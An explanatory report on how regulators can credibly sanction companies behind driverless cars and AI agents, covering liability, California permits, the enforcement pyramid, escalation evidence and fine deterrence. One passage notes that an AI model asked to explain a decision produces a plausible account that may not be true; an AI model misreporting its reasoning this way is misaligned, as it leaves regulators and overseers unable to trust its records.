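# Enforcement tools regulators can credibly use against noncompliant autonomous systems

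## Who answers for an autonomous system, and what a regulator can do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a drone, or a software agent that places orders or writes code. Governments regulate these systems mostly through the companies behind them. They grant and withdraw permission to operate, impose fines, demand repairs and go to court, and in a few places they can order an AI model off the market. Whether a company has reason to fear a given measure depends on whom the law holds responsible and what leverage the regulator has when something goes wrong.

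Traffic law provides a simple example of the difficulty. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody at the wheel. The department said it let the car go because its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025). A California traffic ticket is a notice to appear in court that the driver signs, and the robotaxi had no driver to sign it.

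Legally, though, the car did have an operator. Under the Vehicle Code definition in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The police had no procedure for reaching that person until 1 July 2026, when officers could begin issuing a notice of noncompliance to the company, as California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains.

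### The parties behind the machine

The developer writes the driving software or trains the AI model, and the deployer puts the system to use and answers for it. A robotaxi company is often both, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls it the "manufacturer". The definition in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes anyone who installs autonomous technology in an existing vehicle, so a firm that has never built a car can be a manufacturer.

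A private owner may also have duties, though few concern the driving. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 rules for service beyond testing, the owner must still carry the usual insurance. The manufacturer keeps control of the software and must not let the driving system run on a customer's car until that car has the latest released updates. It must also warn buyers that they can use the system only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit.

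Some people help the car remotely. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time, while a remote assistant gives the system advice or a new goal but does not drive. The remote driver comes closest to being someone an officer could ticket. In permit decisions, though, the company answers for its staff, because the DMV can refuse a permit over any act or omission by a manufacturer's employees, agents or contractors that creates an unreasonable risk.

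A parent company is harder to hold liable. Alphabet controls Waymo, and General Motors controlled the robotaxi firm Cruise, but company law ordinarily treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person. A penalty against the subsidiary can be collected from the parent's own assets only if a statute makes the parent liable, or if the parent took part in the breach or guaranteed payment. The parent still matters to enforcement because it decides whether to keep funding the subsidiary.

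The machine itself is not on this list because a driverless car owns nothing, holds no license and has no liberty to lose. Engineers can change its software, but that is a repair the company has to make. Companies have occasionally tried to shift responsibility to the machine anyway. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) recounts a Canadian case over wrong fare information from an airline's chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

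Since January 2026, a California statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as moving accountability to whoever built, modified or deployed the system. The rule applies only to lawsuits over harm, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the result, or argue that another party was at fault.

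The serious objection concerns foreseeability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation assumes a company knows the risks of its activity and can control them. With software agents, neither may be true. A bank that uses an agent may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier never noticed it, or because it arises only when several firms' components interact. The paper would keep the bank primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties that match what they know and control.

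*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several parties the problem of many hands. One of its examples is an office vending machine at the Wall Street Journal run by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The stakes were trivial, but it is not obvious whether the fault lay with the model, the way the office used it, or people who had learned to exploit it.

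The objection is much weaker against a robotaxi company that writes the software, runs the cars and collects the data. It also concerns blame more than the regulator's leverage. To stop a hazard, a regulator needs a party that can change or switch off the system, and it can often find that party long before anyone settles who was at fault.

### Permits, licenses and registrations

California's deployment permit lets a company run particular models of driverless car in the areas, on the types of road and at the hours the permit states. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up. A company that wants to add a type of road, or to raise the cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, must first get the DMV's approval.

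A license is issued to a person or a business, such as a driver or a manufacturer. A company must hold a manufacturer's license before it applies for a deployment permit. Registration covers a single vehicle and links it to an owner. In California, the registration card must also identify the vehicle as autonomous, but the card does not certify how well the vehicle drives.

The three actions give a regulator very different amounts of leverage. Cancelling a registration takes one car off the road, while suspending a deployment permit can stop a whole fleet across the state. Suspending the manufacturer's license can also stop the fleet, though indirectly, because it entitles the DMV to suspend the deployment permit immediately.

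To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. CPUC (2020) made a DMV deployment permit a condition of its driverless program. Waymo therefore needed approval from both agencies to expand across the Bay Area and Southern California. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the DMV agreed in 2025 and the CPUC in August 2026. Either agency can end the paid service, but only the DMV can take the cars off the road.

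### Approval first, or action after harm

California requires a company to provide evidence of safety before it deploys driverless vehicles. The law firm Covington calculates that an ordinary car needs at least 100,000 test miles, first with a safety driver and then without one, and that a heavy truck needs at least a million. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

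Under US federal law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards, but manufacturers certify their own compliance. The agency then investigates defects and oversees recalls. For nearly a decade it has encouraged developers of driverless cars to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Covington notes that NHTSA neither approves these assessments nor comments on them.

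Requiring approval in advance shifts the burden in a dispute from the regulator to the company. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating, it can suspend a permit the same day. The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force meanwhile, and at the hearing the company must show why it should end. An agency that did not grant permission in advance has no permit to suspend, so it must first establish a defect or violation while the product stays in use.

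The advantage has limits. The DMV must give 30 days' notice unless there is an imminent hazard or another of the listed grounds for immediate action, and if the company promptly asks for a hearing, the order doesn't take effect until the DMV has decided. The approval also rests largely on evidence the company supplies. The rules never define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV wide discretion and lets a company dispute the term's meaning in court.

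Most software agents need no permit, so other regulators matter more for them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what a product can do. In Europe, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. An agent built on a general-purpose model can come under both the AI Office and a national authority, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention. They also note that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

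### The sanctions

The table sets out the main sanctions. The entries for permits describe California's rules.

| Sanction | What it takes from the company | Who can impose it | How fast it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | Courts, and agencies with statutory power to fine, such as the CPUC | After a proceeding, often months or years |
| Operational restriction | Some of its roads, areas, hours or vehicles | DMV | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise after 30 days' notice |
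| Suspension | All operation under the permit until it meets stated conditions | DMV; CPUC for passenger service | DMV: as for a restriction |
| Revocation | The permit itself; the company must apply again | DMV; CPUC for passenger service | DMV: as for a restriction |
| Stayed sanction | Nothing while it meets the condition, the full penalty if it fails | The agency or court behind the penalty | When the company misses the condition |
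| Consent order | Freedom to run part of its business as it chooses | Agencies such as the FTC and NHTSA, with the company's agreement | Once final, usually after long negotiation |
| Enforceable undertaking | The cost of the changes it promises | Regulators with power to accept one, as in Australia; courts enforce it | When the regulator accepts it |
| Liability for false statements | Money or the permit; for individuals, possibly their liberty | Prosecutors and courts; DMV for the permit | At once for a permit if the falsehood concerns safety; slowly in court |
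| Seizure | The machine | Officers or courts with statutory power | At once |
| Recall | The cost of the repair | The manufacturer begins most recalls; NHTSA can order one | Days for a software update, far longer if the company contests it |
| Halt order | The right to offer or run a model or agent | In the EU, the Commission or national authorities | After a formal decision, which the company must then carry out |

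These sanctions differ more in speed than in severity. No fine could have worked as quickly as the DMV's order of 11 November 2026, which barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the order had been in force for six days when the department announced it.

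### Judging a sanction, and believing a threat

A severe sanction can still be a poor one. A regulator can assess a sanction by asking whether it stops the hazard, brings the company into compliance, deters other companies, and keeps truthful information reaching the regulator.

The answers often differ for the same sanction. A suspension stops the hazard on the first day, but it fixes the fault only if the conditions for lifting it are right. A large fine may worry every competitor while the offending cars keep driving. The information test is the easiest to overlook. The DMV gets much of its information from the companies, which must send it crash reports and quarterly figures on miles driven and immobilized vehicles. If companies are reliably punished for what they disclose but not for what they withhold, they will report less. That is a reason to punish concealment more harshly than the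 fault it hides. The DMV's rules lean that way by making misrepresentation of safety information a ground for immediate suspension.

All of this assumes that the regulator's threats are credible, meaning that the company expects the regulator to be able and willing to carry them out if the breach continues. A threat is credible only if four conditions all hold: the regulator has the legal power to act, it has a good chance of detecting the breach, its action would harm the company more than the breach benefits it, and it is prepared to bear the burden of acting.

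A regulator's rules can be overturned, and a company that expects a rule to fall has less reason to obey it now. Covington reported that when California adopted its 2026 rules, the state's Teamsters union vowed to sue and leading state and federal politicians promised to undo them. The firm also thinks federal law might override some of the design requirements.

The expected penalty for a breach is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a breach earns a company $50,000 and carries a fine of $200,000. If the chance of paying is one in ten, the expected penalty is $20,000, which is less than the gain, so a company that considers only money will carry on. Driverless cars are relatively easy to monitor because they drive in public and must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep that data for three years, and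 the DMV can demand further information and suspend a company that fails to answer. Agents leave poorer records. Reed and colleagues observe that a model will produce a plausible explanation of its decision on request, but the explanation may not be true.

The last condition concerns the regulator itself, because enforcement takes staff and money, invites litigation, and may remove a service that the public likes. For AI agents, it also requires technical expertise that governments struggle to afford, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A regulator that can only revoke a permit or do nothing will often do nothing, and companies can predict this. Regulators therefore need intermediate options, such as the DMV's power to restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads. The enforcement pyramid provides them by starting with mild sanctions and keeping severe ones in reserve.

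## Graduated enforcement: the theory and its evidence

The enforcement pyramid came out of a long dispute over whether regulators should punish companies or persuade them. Most academics who studied regulation thought that companies obey the law only when disobedience costs them money, while most regulators thought that persuasion worked. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, called the dispute barren and asked instead when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

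Ian Ayres is an American lawyer and economist. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, interviewed executives and followed inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and came to think that the same manager can be calculating one day and conscientious the next. For-profit nursing homes, for example, often agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone.

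If managers are like that, neither pure strategy works. Companies in a calculating mood exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that relies mostly on punishment insults the managers who meant to comply, and it spends money on litigation that could have paid for inspections. Companies also learn to look for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more specific rules. Ayres and Braithwaite add that a regulator has to rely more on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules, because the rules don't cover the newest hazards.

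### Climbing the pyramid

Responsive regulation is their way of combining the two approaches. The regulator begins with persuasion, escalates if a company resists, and eases off when it complies. These steps are arranged in a pyramid. An early version, in Braithwaite's 1989 seminar paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, rises from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, license suspension and finally license revocation. The pyramid's width at each step shows how often the regulator should use it, with most cases ending at the base and very few reaching the tip. Braithwaite insisted that the theory concerns the pyramid's shape, and that each industry needs its own steps.

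He drew a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the government makes each company write its own rules, then ratifies and enforces them. The next two levels are ordinary government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with mandatory punishment. The voluntary safety self-assessments that NHTSA encourages belong at the base of this pyramid. California's safety case belongs somewhat higher because it is compulsory.

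The rule for raising and lowering enforcement is tit-for-tat, from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. A player cooperates first, retaliates when the other player cheats, and returns to cooperation as soon as the other does. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) applied the rule to regulation with an example about air pollution. Each cell below gives the yearly cut in emissions, which the regulator wants to increase, and the yearly cost to the company.

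| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Scholz based the $2 million and $3 million outcomes loosely on two California cases, one cooperative and one that turned into a costly legal battle. The other two outcomes are hypothetical. In a single encounter, the company and the regulator face a prisoner's dilemma. The company saves money by evading the rules no matter what the regulator does, and the regulator gets cleaner air by being strict no matter what the company does. They end up with 75 tons and a bill of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

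Repeated encounters can change the outcome. Against a regulator that plays tit-for-tat, a company that starts evading saves $1 million in the first round and pays an extra $1 million in every later one. If each encounter has a probability *w* of leading to another, the company can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) later rounds, so evasion costs more than it saves on average once *w* exceeds one half. Neither side has to be public-spirited, but the regulator must be ready both to retaliate and to forgive, and the company must expect to meet it again.

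Punishing a few companies may be enough to make many others comply. Scholz cites a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, based on his experience with price controls during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that about 20 percent of firms obey any rule, 5 percent never will, and the remaining 75 percent comply if they believe the government will punish the 5 percent. These figures are an administrator's impression, but they explain why a regulator might spend heavily on a handful of offenders.

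### Big guns and broken pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite's boldest claim is that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the less often the regulator will need it, because companies will prefer to settle matters lower down. The idea grew out of a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which Braithwaite named "Benign Big Guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its license, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. These agencies hardly ever used such powers or prosecuted anyone, and a lawyer for a consumer group described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

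The data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it is unclear whether their informal pressure worked. An agency that never uses its most severe sanction may have frightened everyone into obedience, or it may be afraid to use it. Braithwaite's own paper points to the second possibility, remarking that regulators whose only effective power is to withdraw a license often have little credibility. His example of a sanction too drastic to use is taking a television station off the air.

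Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, has since conceded that the case for a harsher peak fails when the ultimate sanction is violent, citing research in which nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. That exception has little bearing on business regulation, where the more relevant problem is the gap between a warning and a revocation.

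In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warnings "broken" and suggests it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all. His example of a sound pyramid is Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007. Between a warning and a prosecution, the Irish regulator can issue a compliance notice, obtain a written undertaking, seek a prohibition order or demand a fixed payment.

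### Why the middle step matters

A simple game with invented figures illustrates the gap's effect. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars keep blocking fire engines. The company saves $10 million by not repairing the software, and the regulator values the resulting harm to the public over the coming year at $12 million.

The regulator can send a warning, which costs it $1 million in investigation and staff time. It can also restrict the company by keeping its cars out of the affected districts, or revoke the permit. Either action ends the harm, but revocation is far worse for the regulator because it brings lawsuits, political anger and the loss of a service that riders like. The table shows the position after the company has ignored a warning.

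| Regulator's choice | Cost to the regulator | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the breach | $12 million in continuing harm | Gains $10 million |
| Restrict | $4 million | Saves $10 million, loses $15 million: −$5 million |
| Revoke | $30 million | Saves $10 million, loses $100 million: −$90 million |

In the first case, the regulator cannot impose the restriction, so it can only tolerate the breach or revoke. Tolerating the breach costs the regulator $12 million and revoking costs it $30 million, so it tolerates the breach. A company that knows these figures can predict this and ignores the warning, even though revocation would cost it ten times what it gains from the breach. Doubling the company's loss from revocation would not change the outcome, because the regulator's choice depends on its own costs.

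If the regulator regains the option to impose the restriction, its threat is credible, because restricting costs it $4 million, less than the $12 million of harm. The company would lose $5 million overall by holding out, so it repairs the software when warned. The regulator spends $1 million on the warning and never has to impose the restriction.

Real companies can't see the regulator's figures, and their uncertainty makes the severe sanction more effective. A company that put the chance of revocation above one in ten would make the repair, because its expected loss from a $100 million penalty would exceed the $10 million it gains by not repairing. That may be how raised eyebrows kept Australian broadcasters compliant, if they did. The restriction works alone only if the company puts its chance above two in three. A mild sanction therefore has to be almost certain, and a regulator that can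 restrict companies but seldom does is not much better off than one without that power.

The regulator may still need the top of the pyramid, because a company might defy the restriction and send its cars into the forbidden districts. The regulator must then choose again between $12 million of harm and a revocation that costs $30 million, but the earlier steps may have lowered that cost. Parker (2021) explains in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* that the pyramid should make compliance the better bargain for a calculating company, and should also make coercion look more legitimate because the regulator has tried dialogue first. If the public has watched the company ignore a warning and then a restriction, the political cost of revoking the permit falls. If that brings the regulator's total cost down from $30 million to $10 million, revocation becomes credible too.

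### Does escalation work?

The best quantitative evidence comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act. The EPA classifies repeat offenders as high priority violators, who face more inspections and larger fines.

An oil refinery in Texas shows how graduated enforcement works. In 2011, after the refinery had committed several minor violations, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak put the refinery in the high-priority class. The next year it had a minor release much like the earlier ones, and the regulator doubled the fine because of its high-priority status. The scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it left the class in 2013.

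Blundell and colleagues used seven years of records on plants in the most polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants. They built a model in which a plant weighs the cost of new equipment against the fines, inspections and loss of standing it can expect if it does nothing. They estimated those costs from what plants had done, then simulated what the same plants would do under other rules.

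If the EPA fined every violator alike and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To hold the damage steady without escalation, the agency would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. In an earlier version of the study, being a high priority violator hurt the average plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation with neighbors. Escalation itself mattered, but making the fines climb more steeply than they already did had only a small effect, which fits poorly with the claim that a taller enforcement pyramid always works better.

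A simplified two-period model in the study's appendix explains the saving. A flat fine penalizes a plant for its first violation, before it can fix anything, which takes regulatory effort without changing the plant's decision. Fining only plants that had a violation and failed to invest gives them the same incentive to invest. In the model, every plant worth pressing to invest then does so, and no plant is fined. The restriction in the robotaxi game went unused for the same reason.

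The EPA never abolished escalation, so the study's large percentages come from a simulation, and their accuracy depends on its model of how plants make decisions. In that model, plants always act out of calculated self-interest. The study therefore supports the upper half of the pyramid, where sanctions grow, but doesn't test whether friendly persuasion at the base leads managers to comply out of a sense of duty.

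Research on corporate crime in general gives the theory weaker support. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of four approaches: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and mixtures of several measures. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. *What Works?* links this finding to responsive regulation, and Braithwaite cites the review as evidence for his theory.

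The main result of Schell-Busey and colleagues' review supports graduated enforcement less directly than it appears to, because it concerns the mixture of tools and leaves their order open. A regulator that inspects, educates and fines all at once is using a mixture without moving up the enforcement pyramid. An earlier review by the same team was also more discouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies but few statistically significant effects, and some measures seemed to make offending worse. Studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence. The research organization 3ie, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues'.

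Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker came closer to testing the theory itself. For *The Fels Effect*, they surveyed 999 large Australian companies in 2004 and 2005 about the national competition and consumer regulator. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), they then examined how businesses perceived a regulator's moves and countermoves during an investigation. They distinguished tit-for-tat from a "restorative" style, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm.

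The study found little sign that regulators used tit-for-tat at all. Where they did, there was a little evidence that it improved companies' behavior and none that it improved their attitudes. The restorative style improved attitudes but not behavior. The data record what companies perceived, so regulators may have been more responsive than companies noticed. But a threat works only if the company perceives it, so an escalation that goes unnoticed is also a failure.

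Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found a similar gap at Australia's corporate regulator. The civil penalties in company law would fit an enforcement pyramid, but the agency did not use them as the theory prescribes. Although responsive regulation is among the best-known theories of enforcement, it has had few fair tests, partly because regulators who say they follow it often stay at the base of the pyramid.

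### Objections

Some companies do not respond to escalation. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that competition or the habits of an industry may matter far more to a company than anything its regulator does. If most offenders in an industry ignore advice, a regulator that starts each case with advice wastes time. Baldwin and Black describe an alternative in which the regulator first works out what kind of company it is dealing with and then chooses a response to suit it.

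Braithwaite has since moved some way toward this position. He would still begin with negotiation, but the next step would depend on the company: well-meaning firms would get more dialogue, calculating ones would face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones would lose their licenses. This requires inspectors to judge motives, and Baldwin and Black note research that casts doubt on whether the types are distinct. The problem is smaller when the sanction itself removes the hazard. For example, keeping robotaxis out of a district protects the fire engines there whether the company is stubborn, greedy or unable to write better software.

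A shortage of resources is a more serious problem for the theory, because a regulator can't escalate against breaches it doesn't detect. In Baldwin and Black's example, sea fishing in England, inspectors could check only a tiny share of boats and catches, and auditors called the number of undetected offenses "impossible to determine". Even when a regulator detects a breach, it may lack the money, evidence or political backing for the next step, and the courts may set fines too low to deter offenders.

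Ayres and Braithwaite answer that persuasion is cheap, so a regulator that uses it first can afford to inspect more companies. Publicity can also make up for some missing powers. Scott describes British inspectors of prisons and other public bodies who had no formal sanctions and built a pyramid of sorts from advice, warnings and exposure in the press. These answers are much less useful to a regulator that lacks the means to find a breach than to one that already knows about it, and Baldwin and Black are right that the theory offers little on detection.

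Tit-for-tat can also cause resentment. A nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that one agency's inspectors "always assume the worst" and that they left the staff demoralized. Punishment that demoralizes people can make them abandon the self-regulation that the pyramid depends on. It can also make de-escalation harder than escalation, because a company that has just been prosecuted may not trust a regulator that becomes friendly again. Nielsen and Parker found no improvement in attitudes, which is consistent with this worry but does not show that attitudes got worse.

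The theory's defense is that the regulator punishes only after persuasion has failed and forgives as soon as the company complies. Drawing on field studies of why people obey rules, Gezelius (2019) proposes in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* that tit-for-tat works best where the law matches what people already think is right. If so, a company will more readily accept a penalty for blocking a fire engine than one for filing a report in the wrong format. A regulator that escalates over paperwork may lose goodwill that it will need later.

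Baldwin and Black argue that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of enforcement when a breach could be catastrophic. This is compatible with Braithwaite's view, because he treats starting low as a presumption that the facts can overturn. California's power to suspend a permit the same day for an imminent hazard is one such exception.

The robotaxi game suggests that a broken pyramid does the least harm in an obvious emergency. If the expected harm were $40 million instead of $12 million, revoking the permit at a cost of $30 million would be worthwhile, and the company would know that. A danger that might be grave but that nobody can yet measure is harder to handle. The regulator may estimate that the expected harm is too low to justify revocation, and the company can encourage a low estimate by disputing the evidence.

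Graduated enforcement also depends on repeated encounters, which may not happen. Baldwin and Black note that in some industries a regulator meets each company too rarely to escalate or ease its enforcement. In Scholz's example, once the chance of another encounter falls below one half, companies again do better by evading, and tit-for-tat stops working. Braithwaite's paper partly answers this objection by arguing that the regulator is also playing against the industry as a whole. Trade associations often urge their members to cooperate so that the government doesn't impose stricter rules on everyone, and an association remains when individual companies come and go. This works only if the industry has an association that its members listen to.

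Baldwin and Black report that Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, objects to the pyramid as unfair because it ties the penalty to how cooperative a company is and not to how much harm it did. A cooperative company could cause widespread damage and get a warning, while an uncooperative one gets a heavy penalty for a minor breach. Scott replies that regulators can publish their enforcement policies and decisions, as British agencies agreed to do under the 1998 Enforcement Concordat. Publication makes the treatment predictable but not proportionate to the harm. For that, the regulator would need a minimum response to serious harm that applies however cooperative the company is.

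Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, thinks the pyramid became popular partly because inspectors were flattered by its endorsement of their professional discretion, and partly because scholars could use it to improve regulation without arguing about politics. In the process, readers lost sight of the questions about power and the public interest that Ayres and Braithwaite had cared about. A regulator can follow every step of the pyramid in the right order and still be enforcing a rule that mainly suits the industry.

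Ayres and Braithwaite do reply to this in the book with a proposal they call tripartism, which would give public interest groups a formal role in enforcement so that the regulator and the company cannot settle everything between themselves. Braithwaite still maintains that without such third parties, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Baldwin and Black record doubts about whom these groups would represent and whether they would cause deadlock. Tripartism also does not answer Mascini's point, which concerns what regulators took from the book, and for most of them that was the pyramid.

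### Driverless fleets and AI agents

Graduated enforcement should suit driverless fleets well. A few companies run many cars in public, report to the same agency every quarter and need its permission to grow, so breaches are hard to hide and both sides can expect to keep dealing with each other. Persuasion should therefore settle most problems, provided the company can see that stalling will lead to a restriction. A restricted company should also fix problems faster if it knows what will end the restriction, since tit-for-tat relies on lifting penalties after compliance as well as imposing them after breaches.

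The game predicts that a regulator with no sanction between a letter and a full suspension will tolerate a series of lesser breaches, then act suddenly after a shocking crash, when the harm looks large and acting is politically easier. A company watching such a regulator would learn to fear bad publicity more than breaches, and might be tempted to manage its press coverage.

Threats should also lose force when a company is close to shutting down. A robotaxi firm whose parent is about to stop funding it has little reason to care about next year's permit. Where two agencies share authority, as the DMV and the CPUC do in California, a company may get two different messages and heed the milder one, a kind of interference Baldwin and Black call "white noise".

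AI agents fit the theory much less well. Thousands of businesses may deploy them, most will never deal with a regulator more than once, and the records of what an agent did may be poor. Tit-for-tat is most likely to work with the few large developers whose models the agents run on, because they deal with the same authorities year after year. Even there, the range of sanctions matters, because the theory predicts that a regulator that can only write letters or take a model off the market will mostly write letters.

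These predictions could turn out wrong. If companies gave way just as quickly to agencies that had no severe sanction in reserve, such sanctions would matter less than Ayres and Braithwaite believed. If a bare threat of revocation kept working for years without middle steps, the threat would be more effective on its own than the game implies. And if companies became more secretive after receiving a restriction, the objection about resentment would have been the most serious one.

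## Fines

In Braithwaite's early enforcement pyramid, the civil fine is the first step that costs a company money. It leaves the service running, so a regulator can punish a robotaxi company without stranding its riders, and the amount can vary with the breach. Whether a fine deters the company depends on its size, the chance that it will be imposed, and how much the company gains from the breach, as Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968).

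Call the company's gain from a breach *G*, the fine *F*, and the chance of having to pay it *p*. A company that considers only money will obey if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

*pF* > *G*, which is the same as *F* > *G*/*p*.

Suppose a fleet operator gains $20 million a year by leaving a defect unfixed, and the regulator has a one in four chance of penalizing it. A $20 million fine would equal the gain but would not deter the operator, because the fine's expected cost is only $5 million. The fine has to exceed $80 million for its expected cost to outweigh the gain.

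A regulator could in theory inspect half as often, double its fines and deter just as well, but only if companies are indifferent to risk. In that case, only the product of the chance of being fined (*p*) and the size of the fine (*F*) matters. Becker found this trade attractive because inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the state very little. Managers who like risk, however, respond more to a higher chance of paying than to an equal proportional rise in the fine.

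Delay weakens a fine too. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over its handling of young children's data. TikTok appealed, and The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) reports that it agreed in September 2026 to pay. If the fleet operator could delay payment for three years and earn 8 percent a year on its money, an $80 million fine would cost it about $63.5 million in today's terms. The expected penalty would drop to just under $16 million, less than the gain.

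### Legal maximums

The Safety Act, the US statute behind NHTSA's recalls of defective vehicles, allows fines of up to $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024). Agencies normally raise these figures every year for inflation, but White House budget director Vought told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left them without the necessary price data (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

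If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the cap for a series of violations is high enough to deter gains of up to $34.8 million, which covers the fleet operator's gain in the first year. If the operator expected to keep the defect for two years with the same chance of a penalty, it would gain $40 million, and the fine would have to exceed $160 million, which is more than the law allows. The cap would also be too low to deter a single year's gain if the chance of a penalty fell to one in seven.

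The possible fine also depends on fleet size, because the statute treats each vehicle as a separate violation. If a defect produced one violation per car, a company with 500 cars could be fined up to about $14 million, and a company would need at least 2,871 cars to face a fine above $80 million.

A cap based on turnover, meaning annual revenue, adjusts to the size of the company. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table leaves out the €15 million alternative.

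| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it deters at odds of one in four |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Act, one violation | $27,874 | About $7,000 |
| Safety Act, related series | $139.4 million | $34.8 million |
| 3 percent of a $300 million turnover | $9 million | $2.25 million |
| 3 percent of a $3 billion turnover | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| 3 percent of a $30 billion turnover | $900 million | $225 million |

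A fine capped at 3 percent of turnover can reach $80 million only when turnover is at least about $2.7 billion. This cap suits a large, established company much better than a young robotaxi firm, which could gain more than 3 percent of its turnover from a breach.

Drone operators face smaller fines. In 2024, Congress raised the general maximum for companies that break federal aviation rules from $41,577 to $75,000 per violation. Under a specific penalty, anyone who knowingly or recklessly interferes with firefighters or police using a drone can be fined up to $26,116.

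The Safety Act's civil penalties are weakest for false reporting, where a regulator most needs them. A company that files false or misleading reports faces a maximum of $1,364,624 for a series of violations, about a hundredth of the cap for the defect it might be hiding. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, but under the civil fines alone, lying adds almost nothing to *F* and may greatly reduce *p*.

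All these figures are maximums, and actual fines can be far lower. Cruise, for instance, paid a little over $2 million in total to federal and state authorities after a 2023 crash.

### Companies that cannot pay

A fine can't deter a company if the amount needed is more than the company has. John Coffee, an American law professor, called this the deterrence trap in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981). In his example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the odds of detection are below 10 percent, deterring the company would take a fine of more than $10 million, which it couldn't pay. A fleet operator worth $60 million would be in the same position if it could gain $20 million by breaking the rules and had less than a one in three chance of being fined.

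Fines close to the limit also hurt people who had no part in the breach, such as employees who lose their jobs and suppliers who lose a customer. A judge or regulator who foresees this harm may settle for less. The company can anticipate that leniency, so the threat of a ruinous fine is weak for the same reason as the threat of revocation in the robotaxi game.

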